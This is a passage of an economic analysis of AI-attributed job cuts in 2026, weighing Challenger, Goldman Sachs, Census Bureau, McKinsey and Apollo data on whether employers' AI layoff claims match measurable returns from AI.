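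Shares in Block and Cisco rose significantly after what the Financial Times called announcements on "strategy and headcount reductions", so investors may have liked the strategy more than the layoffs. A few large gains like these can occur alongside a disappointing average. If shares rise 10% after two announcements in ten and fall 2% after the other eight, the average change is +0.4%. Executives who remember Block's gain may still think layoffs are worth trying.

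Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that many of the cuts were meant to "impress" investors and that he had seen no compelling evidence that these companies were automating much work. The share prices are consistent with his view, because executives may have tried to impress investors and failed. But the longer investors fail to reward the cuts, the less sense it makes for executives to keep cutting staff for that reason.

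The best test of the motive for blaming AI would compare AI with the other reasons an employer could have given for the same cut. An executive who has already decided to dismiss 1,000 people has to announce it and can choose only what the announcement says. Goldman Sachs research, as reported by Particle.news, offers suggestive evidence. Shares fell by about 2% on average after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring, and they fell further when the stated reason was restructuring. If that holds up, naming AI could be less damaging to the share price, even though investors dislike the announcement either way.

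Lisa Simon, the chief economist of the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, also doubted the big announcements, telling the Financial Times that she didn't find them "really that credible". But she believed AI was contributing to the decline in hiring, because employees could do "a little bit more with less" and companies had managed while recruiting fewer people than usual. A company that saves money by hiring fewer people has no layoff to announce, so neither the Financial Times nor Ma would have counted it.

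## September to December 2026: whether returns and AI-attributed cuts rose

From January to November 2026, American employers cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts, 2.6 times as many as in the same months of 2025. But in a McKinsey survey run in May and June, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

### The Challenger count in 2026

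The AI-attributed cuts came in bursts. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) gives Challenger's figures for March, and CME Group (2026) gives those for May. 中财网, a Chinese financial news site, reports the November and year-to-date AI totals in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| 2026 | Cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,624 | about 108,000 | 7% |
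| March | 15,341 | about 61,000 | 25% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| The other six months combined | 58,592 | about 307,000 | 19% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

May and November together accounted for 42% of the total cuts attributed to AI. The count barely rose in between. The Irish Times put the year's figure at 112,000 in August, and it had reached only about 121,000 by the end of October. November's figure was the highest since May, so the slow months before it were weak evidence that employers had stopped blaming AI.

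AI's share of all job cuts rose from 4.5% in 2025 to 21%, partly because other cuts fell. Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported that total cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 were down 41% from 2025, when the DOGE cuts to the federal government had raised the total. Without the direct DOGE cuts, the total fell by about a fifth and AI's share rose from about 6% to 21%.

Over the same period, cuts attributed to reasons other than AI and DOGE fell from roughly 822,000 to 550,000, while AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000. These figures are consistent with some employers blaming AI for cuts they would have blamed on restructuring in 2025, but also with AI displacing more people in an otherwise calmer year. Relabelling could account for the entire rise in AI-attributed cuts, but not for most of the drop in other cuts, which was about three times as large.

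A change in how the firm sorts announcements could also inflate the AI count. The firm doesn't seem to have revised its earlier figures, because its total since 2023 (214,218) equals the 71,825 it had published for 2023 to 2025 plus the 142,393 for 2026. But it may have attributed new cuts to AI that it would once have attributed to technological updates. That category had 20,219 cuts in 2025. Adding all of them to the 2025 AI figure gives about 75,000, and the 2026 figure is still nearly twice that.

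By the end of October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common reason given for job cuts, with 130,531 cuts so far that year. They accounted for a third of November's cuts.

### November's cuts outside technology

Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that AI "was back in a big way" in November as a reason for job cuts, and that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing it. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI that month. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts of any kind, so at least 14,000 of the AI-attributed cuts came from other industries.

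If Challenger counted Procter & Gamble's planned cuts under AI, they probably make up most of November's AI total. The household goods maker said that month that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and 中财网 reports that it intends to do this through automation. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012.

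Procter & Gamble's cuts are anticipatory, since it can't already have replaced people whose jobs it plans to remove by 2030. Many of them will presumably still be at work when PwC next publishes its survey. "Automation" in a factory or warehouse may also mean robots and conveyor systems, which have little to do with the chatbots and agents that most of the argument has been about. Insurers also had a record month, with 5,711 cuts. One of them, Allstate, was pursuing an AI efficiency programme and planning to reduce its staff. Insurance involves a lot of reading and writing of documents, as at Harbour Claims, so AI could plausibly do some of that work.

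### Goldman Sachs's estimate

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs produced a similar total for the whole period. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on 4 December that they had counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They include a cut only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. Like Challenger's count, theirs leaves out hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies.

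Challenger's total to the end of October was about 193,000, or 7% lower, and the two figures for October are almost the same. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both counts use the employer's explanation and probably rely on many of the same announcements. If employers were exaggerating AI's role, both totals would be too high.

Goldman's other estimate is more useful because it comes from a model instead of announcements. In June the bank put AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Over a year that would be 132,000 jobs, about 0.1% of private employment and roughly a quarter of the 502,000 that the finance chiefs' answers implied for 2026. The monthly figure is also close to the 12,900 AI-attributed cuts that employers announced in an average month of 2026. But the announced cuts don't subtract any jobs AI added, as the model's net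 figure does, so the similarity doesn't show that employers were honest about the cause.

Goldman also found that industries with more AI adoption had weaker payroll growth (except in manufacturing) and higher unemployment. The bank calls the relationship statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance. But technology companies both adopted AI early and hired too many people during the pandemic, and a simple comparison of industries would not separate the effects of the two.

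The headline of Lichtenberg's article compares the 208,000 with 319,000 construction jobs linked to data centres. The 319,000 is an estimate of how far construction employment exposed to data centres has exceeded its normal trend since 2022, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. Lichtenberg makes fairly clear that subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give AI's net effect on jobs.

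In April Andy Challenger said that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. That could well be true of a single software company with a fixed budget, but job cuts can't be paying for the AI boom as a whole. Goldman puts worldwide AI-related capital spending at more than $1 trillion for 2026. If each of the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in the United States saved $200,000 a year, the savings would total $28 billion, less than 3% of that spending.

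### How many businesses use AI

Limited use of AI could help explain the low returns. In Goldman's December report, 25.0% of establishments in the US Census Bureau's regular business survey were using AI, and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% were using it.

Part of the apparent rise in AI use comes from a change in the survey question. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that the bureau's original question, from September 2023, asked only whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce its goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. About eight points of the rise in a chart that runs from 10% to 25% therefore come from the new wording. On the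 wider question, use rose by about seven points in a year, which is still fast.

Businesses adopted AI faster than they had expected. Six months earlier, they had predicted that about 22.7% of establishments would be using it by now. McKinsey's respondents, by contrast, had expected far more job reductions than they later reported.

The Census Bureau has also asked twice how AI affected a business's total employment over the previous six months:

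| | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok presents these as percentages of firms, but they probably describe only firms that used AI. About 5% of firms used it in the first round, so 5.4% of all firms could hardly have seen an effect. If the figures do cover only users, the share of users reporting a reduction fell slightly while the number of users rose a lot. The newer users may use AI less, especially since the bureau's broader definition included businesses that used it only for tasks such as marketing.

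These answers agree with the first round of the executive survey, in which about nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs. Like that round, they are weak evidence about the layoffs in the news, because the fieldwork ended in February 2026, before employers announced most of the year's AI-attributed cuts.

### McKinsey's survey of profits

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and 37% said AI had contributed to operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes), down from 39% in the 2025 survey. The 2025 survey had 1,993 respondents, according to Silicon Canals, and with samples of that size, a two-point difference could easily be chance. The share reporting large gains, meaning at least 5% of operating profit and value they called "significant", stayed at about 6%.

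PwC's result from late 2025 is closer to McKinsey's than the headlines suggest. PwC's chart shows that 33% of companies improved revenue or costs without worsening the other, and about 10% improved one but worsened the other. Operating profit is revenue minus costs, so between 33% and 43% of PwC's companies should have had a gain in operating profit. McKinsey's 37% is inside that range. PwC surveyed only chief executives, while McKinsey surveyed people at all levels, some of whom may not know what affected their employer's profit. But the comparison shows no sign of a big improvement between the two surveys.

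Companies were still expanding their use of AI. The share of respondents who said AI was scaling across their organisation rose from 38% to 44%. At organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22%. If AI agents reliably raised profits within a few months, some of that gain should have shown up in companies' profits.

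About 20% of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. These costs include charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers bill for. Michael Chui of McKinsey says the price per token has fallen, but companies are using so many more tokens that their spending has grown. At Harbour Claims, a tool that drafts twice as many letters might also cost twice as much, which would reduce profit unless the company sold more or employed fewer people.

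Another possibility is that some companies' returns from AI come at the expense of their software suppliers. Thirty-two per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the equivalent with AI coding tools. The organisation saves a licence fee, while the software company loses a customer and may lay someone off because of AI without having had any return from AI itself.

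McKinsey also found that many respondents who saw no effect on overall profit saw savings or extra revenue in particular departments, most often lower costs in supply chains, customer service and manufacturing. These results don't show whether departmental savings grew, because McKinsey asked about individual uses of AI in 2025 and about whole departments in 2026.

Among respondents at organisations using AI, 14% said it had reduced jobs and 8% said it had increased them. McKinsey found the same pattern when it compared forecasts with results for 552 people who had answered in both years. So the gap between the 32% who expected reductions and the 14% who reported them isn't simply the result of asking different people.

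### Profit margins outside technology

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, used company accounts, which don't depend on executives' guesses. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026), published in August, covers the "S&P 493", the companies in the S&P 500 share index other than seven technology giants. They were spending heavily on AI, but their profit margins hadn't risen. Margins at makers of everyday consumer goods had stayed near 6%, and those in health care had halved since 2015. In October, Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* stated the conclusion more strongly, reporting "zero financial payoff" outside technology.

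The evidence supports only the weaker claim of "no visible payoff". Suppose AI adds 10% to operating profit at the 6% of companies with large gains in McKinsey's survey, and 2% at the other 31% that reported a gain. If all the surveyed companies are the same size, their combined profit rises by about 1.2%, which lifts a 10% margin to 10.1%. Nobody could see that on a ten-year chart of margins, because tariffs, wages and energy prices move them by far more. Competition could also hide the gain. If Harbour cut four jobs and passed the whole $320,000 on to its clients through lower prices, AI would have replaced four people without changing Harbour's profit.

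So Slok's charts and McKinsey's 37% can both be right. But the charts make it unlikely that large companies outside technology had replaced a big share of their staff with AI and kept the savings. That limits what employers such as consumer goods makers and insurers, who dominated November's announcements, can credibly claim. They were cutting jobs although their industries' margins showed no sign yet of a payoff, which again suggests they were acting on a forecast.

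Higher profits at technology companies wouldn't show that they had automated their own jobs, because a chip maker or cloud provider can make large profits by selling AI to other companies. Slok pointed out in June that the value of AI companies rests on a promise that their customers' margins will eventually rise.

### The executive survey's second round

The executive survey should give the best comparison over time, because Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the same questions every six months. They scheduled a second round for May to July 2026 and intended to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. They don't appear to have published the second-round results by early December, and a late-August copy of the paper still contained only first-round answers.

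The American figure will be the most useful one in the new results. In November 2025 American executives estimated that AI had reduced employment by 0.09% over the past three years and expected it to cause a further 1.19% fall over the next three. If that fall were spread evenly, about 0.2 points would have happened by mid-2026, so the new estimate should be near −0.3%. A figure still close to −0.1% would mean that the cuts were behind the forecast, or that executives had expected most of them towards the end of the three years. The average for all countries will be a poor guide, because adding four countries could change it even if executives in the original four gave the same answers as before.

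### Stronger models and slow returns

AI models improved a great deal during 2026, and none of the surveys is recent enough to cover all of that improvement. The chief executives PwC surveyed were describing a year that ended in autumn 2025, and McKinsey stopped collecting answers on 8 June. A company that adopted a new model in September may be getting returns that no published survey covers. The survey results are therefore weaker evidence against a claim in November 2026 that AI has replaced workers than against one made in February.

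Still, models also improved a lot between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and the share of companies reporting a profit from AI didn't change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper whose analysis is mostly from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe "rapid progress" in models but small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on the labour market. They think the recent pickup in American productivity probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, which counts against Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase". They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so a better model can't help them much until they change how they work.

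In research that Fortune (2026) reported in July, Goldman used the history of computers to estimate how long that might take. It found that investment in information technology slightly reduced productivity for the first four years and produced significant gains only after eight, with the effect peaking at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 is treated as equivalent to the personal computer's in 1981, significant gains would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034.

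The dates are unreliable because they rest on one precedent. The delay could be shorter for AI than it was for computers, because companies can add AI to machines they already own and use it to write some of the software they need to adopt it. But reorganising an office around a new tool is slow for reasons that have little to do with how capable the tool is. McKinsey's flat 37% is what one would expect either during such a delay or if the gains were going to stay small.

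Layoffs may follow a different timetable from returns. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. In November, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that Goldman considered the wave delayed and expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. Some sceptics thought managers kept people for reasons unrelated to output. The delay may be shorter than a year, since American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

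If Briggs is right, AI-washing will become harder to identify in a recession. Harbour Claims might keep all 100 employees while business is good, even though its AI tool saves enough time to do without four of them. If it then lost some clients, it might dismiss eight people, four because there are fewer claims and four because of the tool. Its announcement could truthfully blame either the economy or AI, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas would have to count all eight under one cause.
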